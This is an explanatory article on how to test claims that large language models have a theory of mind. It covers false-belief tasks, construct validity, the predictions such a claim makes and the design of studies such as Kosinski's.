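# Testing the claim that language models have a theory of mind: what it predicts and what has been found

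## What it means to say that a language model has a theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. For example, a woman who sees her neighbour patting his pockets on his doorstep supposes that he wants his keys and thinks he has them on him, and she would not be surprised if he checked his car next. Developmental psychologists have studied how children develop this ability since the early 1980s, often using short stories in which a character has a false belief. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Some models answer well, and some researchers have concluded that those models have a theory of mind. Others disagree, and much of the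 disagreement is about what it means to "have" one.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one, meaning whether they attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them yields predictions about what others will do. The theory need not be a good one. Premack and Woodruff wanted to know whether chimpanzees infer any mental states, and left for later whether they infer all the states that people do, or do so on the same occasions.

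Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videos of an actor in a cage struggling to reach some bananas, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff believed that she understood what the actor wanted, but they granted that she might have been completing sequences familiar from her own life, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place, and that this experiment could not rule out either explanation.

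### Two stories about false belief

Several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a stricter test would need someone with a false belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why with an example. Suppose Ann knows that there is chocolate in a basket and expects Ben, who is looking for food, to look there. She may be basing this on what Ben believes or just on where the chocolate is. The two methods give different predictions only when Ben is wrong about its location.

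Researchers therefore use the false-belief task, in which the test-taker is given a story about a character who believes something untrue, and must say what the character thinks or will do. The task has two classic forms.

In an unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, Nadia puts a letter in the desk drawer and goes out. While she is out, her brother Tom moves the letter to his coat pocket. Nadia comes home and wants the letter. The reality question is where the letter is now, and the answer is Tom's coat pocket. The belief question is where Nadia will look first, and the answer is the drawer, because she left the letter there and did not see Tom move it.

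*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced the best-known version, the Sally-Anne task, which was adapted from a puppet play by the psychologists Wimmer and Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to her own box. The experimenter then asked where Sally would look for the marble, where it really was, and where it had been in the beginning. The last two are control questions. They are needed because a child who missed the move would also point to the basket, and would get the belief question right without understanding anything about Sally. All 61 children answered both control questions correctly, so forgetting the story cannot explain failures on the belief question. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed the belief question on both trials, while 23 of the 27 typically developing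 preschoolers passed it on both.

In an unexpected-contents task, the label on a container misdescribes what is inside. A metal tin on a kitchen shelf is full of buttons, and its label reads "tea". Omar, who has never seen the tin before, takes it down and reads the label without opening the lid. What is in the tin? Buttons. What does Omar think is in it? Tea. Every detail of the set-up does some work here: if the tin were made of glass, or if Omar had filled it himself, the right answer to the belief question would be buttons. (Tomer Ullman's altered stories for language models exploit exactly this sort of change.)

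Children often do this task in a form where they are fooled themselves. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, asks what is in it, reveals a pencil, and then asks what the child had thought was inside. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) compared the idea that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief with simpler explanations, such as that they forget the facts or misunderstand the question. Language models are given a written story about somebody else. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics*, a 2024 collection of such tests, has twenty stories of each form.

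### Passing the test and having the ability

Two decades before the language models discussed here, Bloom and German argued that the false-belief task does not define theory of mind, because someone can pass it without having a theory of mind or fail it despite having one.

The Sally-Anne task requires a lot besides theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds, who tend to fail this task, also fail one in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. The photograph task involves no false beliefs, so three-year-olds may fail the Sally-Anne task for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

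Theory of mind also involves more than the false-belief task tests. Bloom and German cite a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds wanted a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often when their parent had not been there to see where it went. They were adjusting to what the parent knew, though they were too young to pass the false-belief task. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of tests for language models. Psychologists commonly separate cognitive theory of mind, which concerns beliefs, intentions and knowledge, from affective theory of mind, which concerns emotions. False-belief stories test only the cognitive part, yet researchers have treated high scores on them as evidence of theory of mind as a whole.

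Bloom and German thought that passing the task was informative, even if failing it was not. A pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding. But this inference assumes that the subject has not read about the task, which is a safe assumption for toddlers and chimpanzees. A language model may well have met the task and its answer in its training text. Or it may have learned a shortcut that happens to work, such as presuming that the character in this kind of story is always mistaken, which *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions as a known worry. A model's success therefore needs explaining. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Michal Kosinski's much-discussed report of high scores, recommends the approach of researchers who work with animals, which is to rule out alternative explanations,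 including associative learning, and build the case slowly from several kinds of evidence.

### Constructs and the relations around them

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety, intelligence or theory of mind directly, so they have to infer them from performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of its relations to tests and to other constructs predicted by a theory.

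In one of their examples, students who score high on a new test also sweat more at the palms when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. More data can separate the two explanations. The test correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is (a correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation). It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, although a measure of ambition should correlate with both.

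The link with the anxiety scale is a convergent relation, a predicted positive association between measures that should go together. The lack of a link with vocational aim is a discriminant relation, a predicted weak or absent association between measures of things that should be distinct. People tend to look for convergent relations and forget discriminant ones, but in this example the near-zero correlations are what rule out ambition.

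The same reasoning applies to theory of mind. If the story of the letter and the story of the tin both draw on the ability to work out what somebody believes, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If scores on both merely tracked how much text a model can keep in view, they would look more like memory tests. For a discriminant relation, "weak or absent" will often mean a noticeably weaker correlation and seldom a correlation of zero, because mental abilities in people generally correlate to some degree. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants researchers to write such a network down before they build a test.

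### The same answers, the same computation, or a theory

All of this concerns what a model with a theory of mind should do. It doesn't settle whether the model must also do it the way people do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the dispute about language models comes from leaving this question open.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model could match people. A person observes an action *A* and uses some computation *f* to infer a mental state *M* that would explain it. A model receives a description of the same action and uses its own computation *f′* to arrive at *M′*. Behaviour-matching requires that *M* = *M′*, meaning that the model gives the answers that people give. Computation-matching requires that *f* = *f′*, meaning that the model reaches its answers by the same computation as people.

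Multiplication shows why the difference matters. A system could store a long table of pairs of numbers with their products and look up each answer. That is enough for someone who needs only the products in the table, but it doesn't show that the system has learned to multiply. Testing it on a pair missing from the table would reveal that it only looks up answers. People also use something like a lookup table for some arithmetic, as Hu and colleagues note, so the human computation need not be the elegant one.

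A stronger reading adds that the computation must be theory-like. On this view the observer has a working model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and runs it backwards. People who want a thing generally go where they think it is; Nadia is walking to the drawer; so she probably wants the letter and thinks it is there. Some psychologists put this in the language of probability:

P(*M* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *M*) × P(*M*)

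The probability that Nadia is in mental state *M*, given that she did *A*, is proportional to how likely *A* would be if she were in that state, multiplied by how likely the state was to begin with. The theory supplies the factor P(*A* | *M*), because it describes what people with given beliefs and desires tend to do.

Researchers have not settled whether people use a theory to understand other minds. People may instead use their own decision-making to simulate the other person, or judge the person's mental state more or less directly from visible features of behaviour. For Hu and colleagues, a theory-like match is one kind of computational match, and a model that matches people's computations also matches their answers. If people mostly simulate, a model that copied them perfectly would therefore satisfy the computation-matching reading but not the theory-like one.

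A model might have a crude theory of its own, use it to attribute beliefs and desires, and often get them wrong by human standards. Premack and Woodruff would have counted that as a theory of mind, since they asked only whether the chimpanzee attributes mental states at all. Hu and colleagues' scheme excludes it, because each of their readings requires a match with people.

They object most to inferring that a system that passes the Sally-Anne task can attribute false beliefs, and therefore has a theory of mind. Their counterexample is a robot that passes the mirror test. In that test, an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and lets it look in a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot with a single rule, which is to move its arm to its forehead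 when a red dot comes into view. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never valid for people. Neither conclusion follows, because the test can be valid for children, who have no such rule, and still give no evidence about a machine that does.

A language model is very different from this robot. Nobody wrote a Sally-Anne rule into it, and it handles stories that are quite different from one another. But the robot example shows that passing the test is not enough to establish what computation produced the answer.

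The behaviour-matching reading supports claims of the form "on stories of this kind, the model answers as people do". Test scores are direct evidence for or against such a claim, provided that people have taken the same test. The claim helps predict how the model will handle more stories of that kind, but it is little help in predicting what the model will do in situations unlike those in the test.

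Computation-matching supports the bolder claim that the model will succeed and fail where people do, even in untested cases. Evidence for this claim has to come from stories where a shortcut and a genuine attribution of belief lead to different answers, or from examining the model's internal workings. The evidence will always be indirect, since a large enough lookup table could reproduce any finite set of answers. Hu and colleagues also admit that it is unclear what "the same computation" means when comparing a pattern of activity spread across a network with a psychologist's symbolic description, but they still favour this reading. In their account, most positive reports about language models rest on matching answers, while most negative ones are about the computation, so both can be true of the same model.

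On the theory-like reading, a model with a theory of mind represents beliefs and desires as causes of action and reasons from them. This is the hardest claim to support, and correct answers support it least. It is also fairly close to how most people would understand the phrase. Freiesleben points out that people understand words like "reasoning" as they would if applied to a person, and expect the related abilities as well. Someone who learns that a chatbot has a theory of mind will expect it to notice when a user has misunderstood something, not only to answer questions about test stories involving a marble and a basket.

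## Which predictions the claim makes, and how strongly they should hold

Suppose a researcher gives a model the story of Omar and the tin of buttons, but with the tin made of glass, and the model still answers that Omar expects tea. Someone who thinks the model has a theory of mind can reply that it doesn't know enough about glass. If the model gets the glass tin right, a sceptic can reply that it must have read a similar story. Either reply may be correct, but people can find such a reply to any result if nobody has said beforehand what the claim predicts. It is better to write down the predictions, and the results that would count against them, before running the tests.

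### Freiesleben's four steps

Freiesleben divides this work into four steps. His worked example is reasoning, and he mentions theory of mind only as another ability that researchers attribute to language models, so the application to theory of mind here is not his.

A researcher first defines the network by listing the narrow tasks that make up the ability and saying how the ability relates to others. Freiesleben takes his example network for reasoning from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities with three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The top level is a general factor, which accounts for why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The example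 network predicts a positive relation between reasoning and working memory, and none between reasoning and emotional intelligence.

For theory of mind, the narrow tasks would include both kinds of false-belief story, working out what someone wants from what they do, and telling a lie from a joke. The neighbouring abilities would include language and general reasoning. Listing these first guards against what psychologists call construct underrepresentation, where a test misses part of the ability. A researcher who starts by collecting Sally-Anne stories will probably leave out the other tasks.

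The second step is to build a test for each narrow task and check it in three ways. The items should represent the task fairly, and the test-taker should not have seen them before (content validity). Two tests of the same task by different researchers should give strongly correlated scores (concurrent validity). If someone uses the score to forecast something, the forecast should be accurate (criterion validity). For example, a company that picks a tutoring chatbot by its false-belief score should check that high-scoring chatbots notice when a pupil has misunderstood.

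The third step is to check the statistical relations. Freiesleben defines the score for an ability as a weighted average of the scores on its tasks. The researcher computes this score for every model on a leaderboard and checks whether the correlations between abilities match the network. If scores rise with something that should be separate, this suggests that the test also measures some unrelated ability.

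If the correlations and the network disagree, the fourth step is to change one or the other. It can be hard to tell which is at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom would object to the whole procedure. On his account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores, and no correlation is large enough to establish that. Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess theory of mind as an inner attribute. Research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about particular places or adding numbers. And if there is a common cause, it should produce systematic correlations, so their absence in a model is some reason to doubt the cause. This seems right, but it makes the correlations a necessary condition at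 most. Even if a model fit the whole network, it would still be an open question whether it has a theory of mind that causes its scores.

### Keeping the answer and changing it

The predictions have to come from the definition of theory of mind. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) describes how the mental states in a false-belief story depend on one another. In Nadia's case, she saw the letter go into the drawer, so she believes it is there. She wants it, so she goes to look, and her belief determines where. Because the belief is false, she will be surprised. None of these steps depends on her name.

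It follows that a model with a theory of mind should be "robust", but that word covers two opposite demands.

One prediction is that a model with a theory of mind should keep its answer after an answer-preserving change, which is an edit that leaves the correct answer the same. Examples are changing Nadia's name to Farid, replacing the drawer with a kitchen cupboard, or adding a sentence about the rain. None of these edits affects what the character saw, so the model should still name the place where the character left the letter.

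The claim also requires the model to change its answer when a small edit changes the correct one. Such an edit is an answer-changing alteration. For example, if Nadia glances back through the window and sees Tom put the letter in his coat, she knows where it is, and the model should say that she will look in the coat. The glass tin is another example, because Omar can see the buttons inside it.

A model can meet one demand and completely fail the other. Suppose a model always names the place where the character left the object. It gets all twenty stories with new names right, but none of the twenty stories in which the character sees the move. A second model guesses at random between the two places and gets about ten right in each set. If a researcher averages the two sets into one robustness score, both models get about 50%, which hides the difference between following a fixed rule and guessing.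 Researchers therefore need to report the two scores separately.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it preserves the answer. Even a seemingly minor change, from "Nadia went out" to "Nadia went out into the hall", might lead a reader to think that she could see Tom from the hall. The safest course is to have people answer the edited stories too, and to call an edit answer-preserving only if their answers stay the same.

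*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) combines both kinds of edit in one set of 192 passages, built from twelve templates. In some passages the character sees someone move an object and in others she doesn't, which changes the right answer. The passages also differ in the order in which they mention the two places, and in whether the last sentence says where the character "thinks" the object is or where she "looks for" it. Neither of these differences should affect the answer. Rivière and colleagues also include plain factual questions, such as where the object was at the end, since a model that has lost track of the object is unlikely to work out what a character believes about it.

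### Coherence, abstractness and consistency

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) treats a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. On this view, the claim also predicts that a language model's theory of mind should be coherent, abstract and consistent.

A theory of mind is coherent if it always combines beliefs, desires and the effort of acting by the same principles. Suppose Nadia would be happy with either the letter or a copy of it, and thinks the letter is upstairs and the copy is on the table beside her. She will presumably take the copy. If she dislikes the copy because it is blurred, she may climb the stairs. A system that includes the effort of climbing the stairs in one version of the story and leaves it out in the next is not applying the same principles.

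A theory of mind is abstract if its principles carry over to situations that look different. Muchovej and colleagues pair a story about fruit in a nearby box and a distant basket with a story about films that start in 5 or 90 minutes. Every combination of beliefs and desires in one story has a counterpart in the other, with waiting in place of walking. Someone who understands why a person would cross a room for an apple should also understand why she would wait for a romance film.

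It is consistent if it explains behaviour and predicts behaviour in the same way. Let *F* be the system's way of predicting an action *A* from a belief *B*, a desire *D* and the state of the world *S*. Let *I* be its way of inferring a belief from an action. Then consistency requires that

if *I*(*A*, *D*, *S*) = *B*, then *F*(*B*, *D*, *S*) = *A*.

For example, suppose a model reads that Nadia wants her letter and is walking to the coat rack, and infers that she thinks the letter is in a coat. Someone then asks the model, in a new conversation, where a woman will go if she wants a letter and thinks it is in a coat. The model should say the coat rack. If it says the desk, its answer implies that the belief it attributed to Nadia would not have led her to the coat rack.

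This test is lenient in that many beliefs can lead to the same action, and the model only has to infer one of them. Muchovej and colleagues also use a stricter test, in which the model's probabilities for the different beliefs should match those calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own predictions.

A system can be consistent and still be wrong about people. For example, it might think that people avoid the things they want. When it sees Nadia walk to the coat rack, it infers that she thinks the letter is somewhere else, and it predicts that anyone who thinks so will walk to the coat rack. Such a system would have a theory of mind, even though the theory would be useless for understanding Nadia. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately allow for such theories, because theories of mind differ between children and adults and vary somewhat across cultures, and a model's might be even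 stranger. This puts them closer to Premack and Woodruff than to Hu and colleagues.

Muchovej and colleagues expect correlations at or near the maximum of 1 for abstractness and consistency. GPT-4o, the one model they tested, fell well short. The expectation is high but reasonable, because two stories with the same structure are the same problem for a system that has a theory of mind, so its answers to one should predict its answers to the other.

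### The predictions in a table

Three more predictions concern what a model does with a belief once it has inferred it, and how its scores relate to other scores.

A model that attributes a false belief to Nadia should use that attribution to predict and explain what she does, because the definition requires it. The claim also predicts, slightly less strongly, that the model will use the attribution in its own choices. If Nadia asks a chatbot to help her find the letter, and the chatbot knows about the move, it should tell her that Tom has it. But it might fail to do so for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as a habit of answering only the literal question. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2023), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, cite research on adults that similarly separates the ability to infer what others think from the inclination to do so.

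People's beliefs and desires explain where a character in a false-belief story looks, and they also explain why people tell white lies or make ironic remarks. Models that do well on false-belief stories should therefore tend to do well on tests of white lies and irony too. If theory of mind is a separate ability, a model's general capability should not fully explain its scores.

| Prediction | Where it comes from in the definition | A result that would count against it |
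|---|---|---|
| Answers stay the same after answer-preserving changes | A belief depends on the character's evidence, which does not include names or wording | The model names the drawer for Nadia and the coat for Farid |
| Answers shift correctly after answer-changing alterations | New evidence gives the character a new belief | The model still says that Omar expects tea when the tin is glass |
| Answers agree across question formats | One belief lies behind what the character thinks, where she looks and what surprises her | The model says that Nadia will look in the drawer, and that finding it empty won't surprise her |
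| Answers agree across settings with the same structure | The principles that link mental states to behaviour are general | The model allows for the cost of walking but ignores the matching cost of waiting |
| Inferred beliefs guide predictions and choices | Theory of mind includes using mental states to predict and explain behaviour | The model says that Nadia thinks the letter is in the drawer, and predicts that she will go to the coat |
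| Scores rise with scores on other social reasoning | The same mental states explain lies, irony and hints | Models that do better on false-belief stories do no better on lies and irony |
| Scores are partly separate from general ability | The ability concerns mental states in particular | False-belief scores follow scores on physical puzzles as closely as they follow scores on other social tests |

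### Which tests belong in the network

The last two predictions depend on comparing the right tests, and many tests described as theory-of-mind tests may not measure it. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic ones in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require representing another person's mental state.

They propose two criteria. Under the mentalizing criterion, success must require representing a mental state, so that simpler processes such as recognising a familiar expression would not be enough. Under the non-merging criterion, success must require the test-taker to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. The story of Nadia meets the second criterion because the reader knows that the letter is in the coat but has to answer "the drawer".

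A true-belief control, in which Nadia watches the move, can't show on its own whether an answer follows her belief, because someone who ignores Nadia and reports where the letter is will also get it right. The control is still useful because anyone who answers "the drawer" out of habit will fail it. Testing whether the answer follows her belief therefore requires both this story and the one in which she doesn't see the move.

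On this analysis, as Montgomery and colleagues summarise it, false-belief tasks qualify, and so do the Strange Stories, in which the test-taker explains why a character has said something that isn't literally true. The eyes test and the Frith-Happé animations do not qualify. In the eyes test, people choose the word, such as "suspicious", that fits a photograph of someone's eyes, which they can do without considering what anybody believes. In the animations, two triangles move as if one were coaxing or mocking the other. So if a model does well on false-belief stories and badly on the eyes test, this would be little evidence about whether it has a theory of mind.

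### How closely the tests agree in people

Correlations between theory of mind tests are surprisingly weak among people, which helps in deciding how strong they should be among models. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, and found minimal correlations in every group. Among the adults, the correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, according to Montgomery and colleagues. Among the younger children, according to Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, false-belief scores were not significantly associated with scores on the eyes test or on a test of noticing faux pas.

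Montgomery and colleagues thought the choice of tests might partly explain this, since Warnell and Redcay had aimed for variety without a theory of which tests should agree. They gave 207 undergraduates five tests: stories about false beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs; the Strange Stories; the animations; the eyes test; and a questionnaire on which people rate how well they see things from someone else's point of view. They also measured vocabulary. The table gives the correlations. Its first row gives each test's reliability, which is how well the test's items agree with one another, with a maximum of 1.

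| | False belief | Strange Stories | Animations | Eyes test | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Strange Stories | 0.27 | | | | |
| Animations | 0.19 | 0.18 | | | |
| Eyes test | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | | |
| Questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.03 | |
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.12 |

False belief and the Strange Stories correlate more highly than any other pair of theory-of-mind tests, as Quesque and Rossetti's analysis would predict. The correlation drops only slightly, to 0.26, after controlling for vocabulary, social background and executive function (the skills of controlling attention, holding back a first response and switching between rules). The animations fit the analysis less well. A factor analysis, which finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, grouped them with the other two tests, although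 by Quesque and Rossetti's criteria it should not have.

Some of the weakness comes from the tests being noisy. In the classical theory of testing, noise shrinks a correlation by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

For false belief and the Strange Stories, the square root is about 0.58, so these versions of the tests would correlate at only about that level even if they drew on exactly the same ability. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.27 by 0.58 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.47, which is respectable. The same calculation for the eyes test and the Strange Stories gives only about 0.21, so noise doesn't fully explain their low correlation.

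Children's results depend a good deal on the versions of the tests. Hayward and Homer, whose study Montgomery and colleagues discuss, found a correlation of just 0.06 between second-order false belief and the Strange Stories in 107 children aged 7 to 13. But some children had trouble understanding the Strange Stories, and the analysis could use only the stories they understood. Devine and Hughes, in *Silent Films and Strange Stories*, found much clearer agreement between the Strange Stories and a film version they made. In 230 children aged 8 to 13, all the items from both tests reflected a single underlying factor. *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (2015) reports that scores on that factor were very stable in 460 children who took items from both tests twice, a month apart. These two tests agree, but Devine and Hughes designed the film test to resemble the Strange Stories.

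Many tests are also too easy for adults. Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies using 75 measures and found that scores were often close to the maximum, few studies reported reliability, and the relations between measures were inconsistent. If every adult passes the Sally-Anne task, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything, even though every adult has the ability.

### How the tests relate to everything else

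In people, theory of mind is also linked to abilities that are not especially social. An analysis of studies across the lifespan, cited by Montgomery and colleagues, found that the harder theory-of-mind tests had an average correlation of 0.376 with language and 0.152 with inhibition (holding back a first response). Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged 3 to 6 and found a moderate association between false-belief understanding and executive function. Children's early executive function predicted their later false-belief understanding, but not the other way round. Devine and Hughes conclude that executive function helps children acquire this understanding as well as show it in a test.

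The link with social behaviour is no stronger. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with better theory-of-mind scores helped, cooperated and comforted more, but the correlation was only 0.19. The correlation was about the same whether or not the test involved false beliefs.

These figures complicate the discriminant prediction, because theory of mind is not clearly separate from general ability in people either. Among Montgomery and colleagues' undergraduates, false-belief scores correlated almost as strongly with vocabulary (0.25) as with the Strange Stories (0.27). *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, a study mainly about vision, gave 89 children and adults the eyes test and two kinds of short story. Eyes scores correlated at 0.42 with scores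 on stories about mental states and at 0.35 with scores on control stories about physical events. The adults did better than the children on the eyes test, so age differences may have raised both correlations. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, notes recent research suggesting that such tests may partly reflect general cognitive ability. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, say that psychologists still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single thing.

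### What the human results change

All of these correlations compare people with one another. A correlation of 0.27 means that undergraduates who do better than their classmates on one test are slightly more likely to do better on the other. It has no bearing on whether an undergraduate will change her answer when the name Nadia is changed to Farid.

The first five predictions in the table are about a single model's answers. If a model works out what Nadia believes from what she saw, its answer should depend on whether she saw the move, but not on her name. This follows from the definition, and would do so even if scores on different theory-of-mind tests had never correlated in people.

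These predictions should therefore hold strongly, allowing for ordinary mistakes. If a question has two possible answers and a model is right 90% of the time, with random errors, it will give the same answer to the original and renamed stories 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). An agreement rate of 82% is no evidence that the model reacts to names. Evidence of that would be errors concentrated in one version, or lower agreement between the two versions than between two attempts at the same version. The model can also be compared with people who answer the same edited stories. Young children's answers also depend on presentation. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001) combined 178 studies, partly because some had found conditions under which three-year-olds did better.

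The human results weaken the prediction about other social reasoning. Undergraduates' scores on false-belief stories and irony correlate below 0.8, so requiring a correlation that high would imply that undergraduates lack a theory of mind. A fairer prediction is that the correlation will be positive, and higher than the correlation between false-belief scores and a matched test that has nothing to do with minds. The prediction about general ability should also be weakened, because some overlap with language and reasoning is normal. It would count against the claim if false-belief scores added nothing to what general ability already predicts about other social reasoning.

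Noisy tests are less of an excuse for models than for people, because a model can be given eighty Strange Stories to explain, while an undergraduate may not be willing to explain more than eight. By the standard formula relating a test's length to its reliability, ten times as many equally good stories would raise a reliability of 0.48 to about 0.90. This estimate applies to a group that varies as much as the undergraduates did, and a group of models might vary more or less.

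If models vary a great deal, though, a high correlation is easier to get and is weaker evidence for the claim. Montgomery and colleagues chose a narrow age range because a wide one mixes up differences between individuals with differences between ages. Putting a tiny model and a very large one in the same sample would cause the same problem. The comparison with a non-social test is important because the large model will probably do better on false beliefs, irony and long division, and all three scores will correlate.

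Relations found in people also may not hold for models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether tests have measurement invariance, which means that people or systems with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. They gave personality questionnaires to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the leading models of the time. All three tended to agree with statements regardless of content, so a model might describe itself as both extraverted and introverted. Their answers also lacked the five separate dimensions that such questionnaires find in people. Sühr and colleagues concluded that the scores did not mean the same thing for models as for people.

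The worry applies to any network that comes from human data, even though those models are old now and a personality questionnaire is not a false-belief test. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may differ from the human one, but he would still start from the human one because it keeps words like "reasoning" close to what people mean by them. The worry mostly concerns the last two predictions in the table. If a model's false-belief score has no connection with its grasp of irony, the model may lack a theory of mind, or its abilities may be related in a different way from human abilities. That difference would not explain why the model predicts that Nadia will look in the drawer and Farid in the coat.

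## Measuring success on false-belief tests

A researcher first measures how often a model succeeds on ordinary false-belief stories, because testing whether its answer stays correct when the story changes is of little use if it can't answer the original. The stories must be chosen carefully, since a model can do well on a poorly chosen set by following a rule that has nothing to do with beliefs.

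In 2022 the best models still failed false-belief tests. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about the object's actual locations. On questions about where a character would look, or where one character thought another would look, it never got more than 60% right.

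When given four worked examples, GPT-3 did best on stories in which the character had seen the object being moved, apparently because it tended to name the object's latest location. That answer is right only if the character saw the move. Sap and colleagues considered success on such questions necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind. On that view, GPT-3's failure was evidence that it lacked theory of mind, but a pass would have needed further checks.

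### Forty tasks with eight stories each

A few months later, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that newer models were passing false-belief tests. Kosinski posted the first version on 4 February 2023 and revised it several times before *PNAS* published it in late 2024. The final study design is much stricter than the original.

The test set has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models were trained on text collected before September 2021. That text is very unlikely to have included the new stories, though it probably included descriptions of the Sally-Anne test.

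In one unexpected-contents task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete a sentence. In one prompt, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___, and the right answer is "popcorn". In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, and the right answer is "chocolate". The first prompt tests whether the model has followed the story, and the second tests whether it can predict what Sam believes. Kosinski reset the model after each prompt so that its previous answer couldn't affect the next one. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so the model can't succeed by choosing the more frequent word.

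In one unexpected-transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to identify which container the cat jumps out of and where John will look for it.

Each task also has three true-belief controls, which change the story just enough to make the character's belief correct.

| Version | Sam and the bag | Sam's belief | John and the cat | John's belief |
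|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label without looking inside | Chocolate | John is away when Mark moves the cat | Basket |
| The character sees | Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | John is in the room when Mark moves the cat | Box |
| The character hears | A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes him | Popcorn | Mark phones John and tells him, and John believes him | Box |
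| Nothing misleading happens | The label reads "popcorn" | Popcorn | Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket | Basket |

Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping popcorn and chocolate, or the box and the basket. Each task therefore has eight stories, each with two prompts. A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 continuations right.

### What the controls and reversals rule out

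We can see why there are so many stories by working out how a few crude rules would score. The next table shows how many of the eight belief prompts each rule gets right. The counts are the same for both kinds of task.

| Rule | False-belief story and its reversal (2) | Controls and their reversals (6) | Total (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the label, or name the place where the character left the object | 2 | 2 | 4 |
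| Name the real contents or the real location | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Assume that the character is wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always give the same word, such as "popcorn" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

None of these rules would solve a single one of Kosinski's tasks. But if he had used only the false-belief stories and their reversals, a model that repeated the label would have got full marks on the unexpected-contents tasks. The reversals are useful for detecting a model that favours one word, but they can't detect a rule that gives the right answer to both a story and its reversal.

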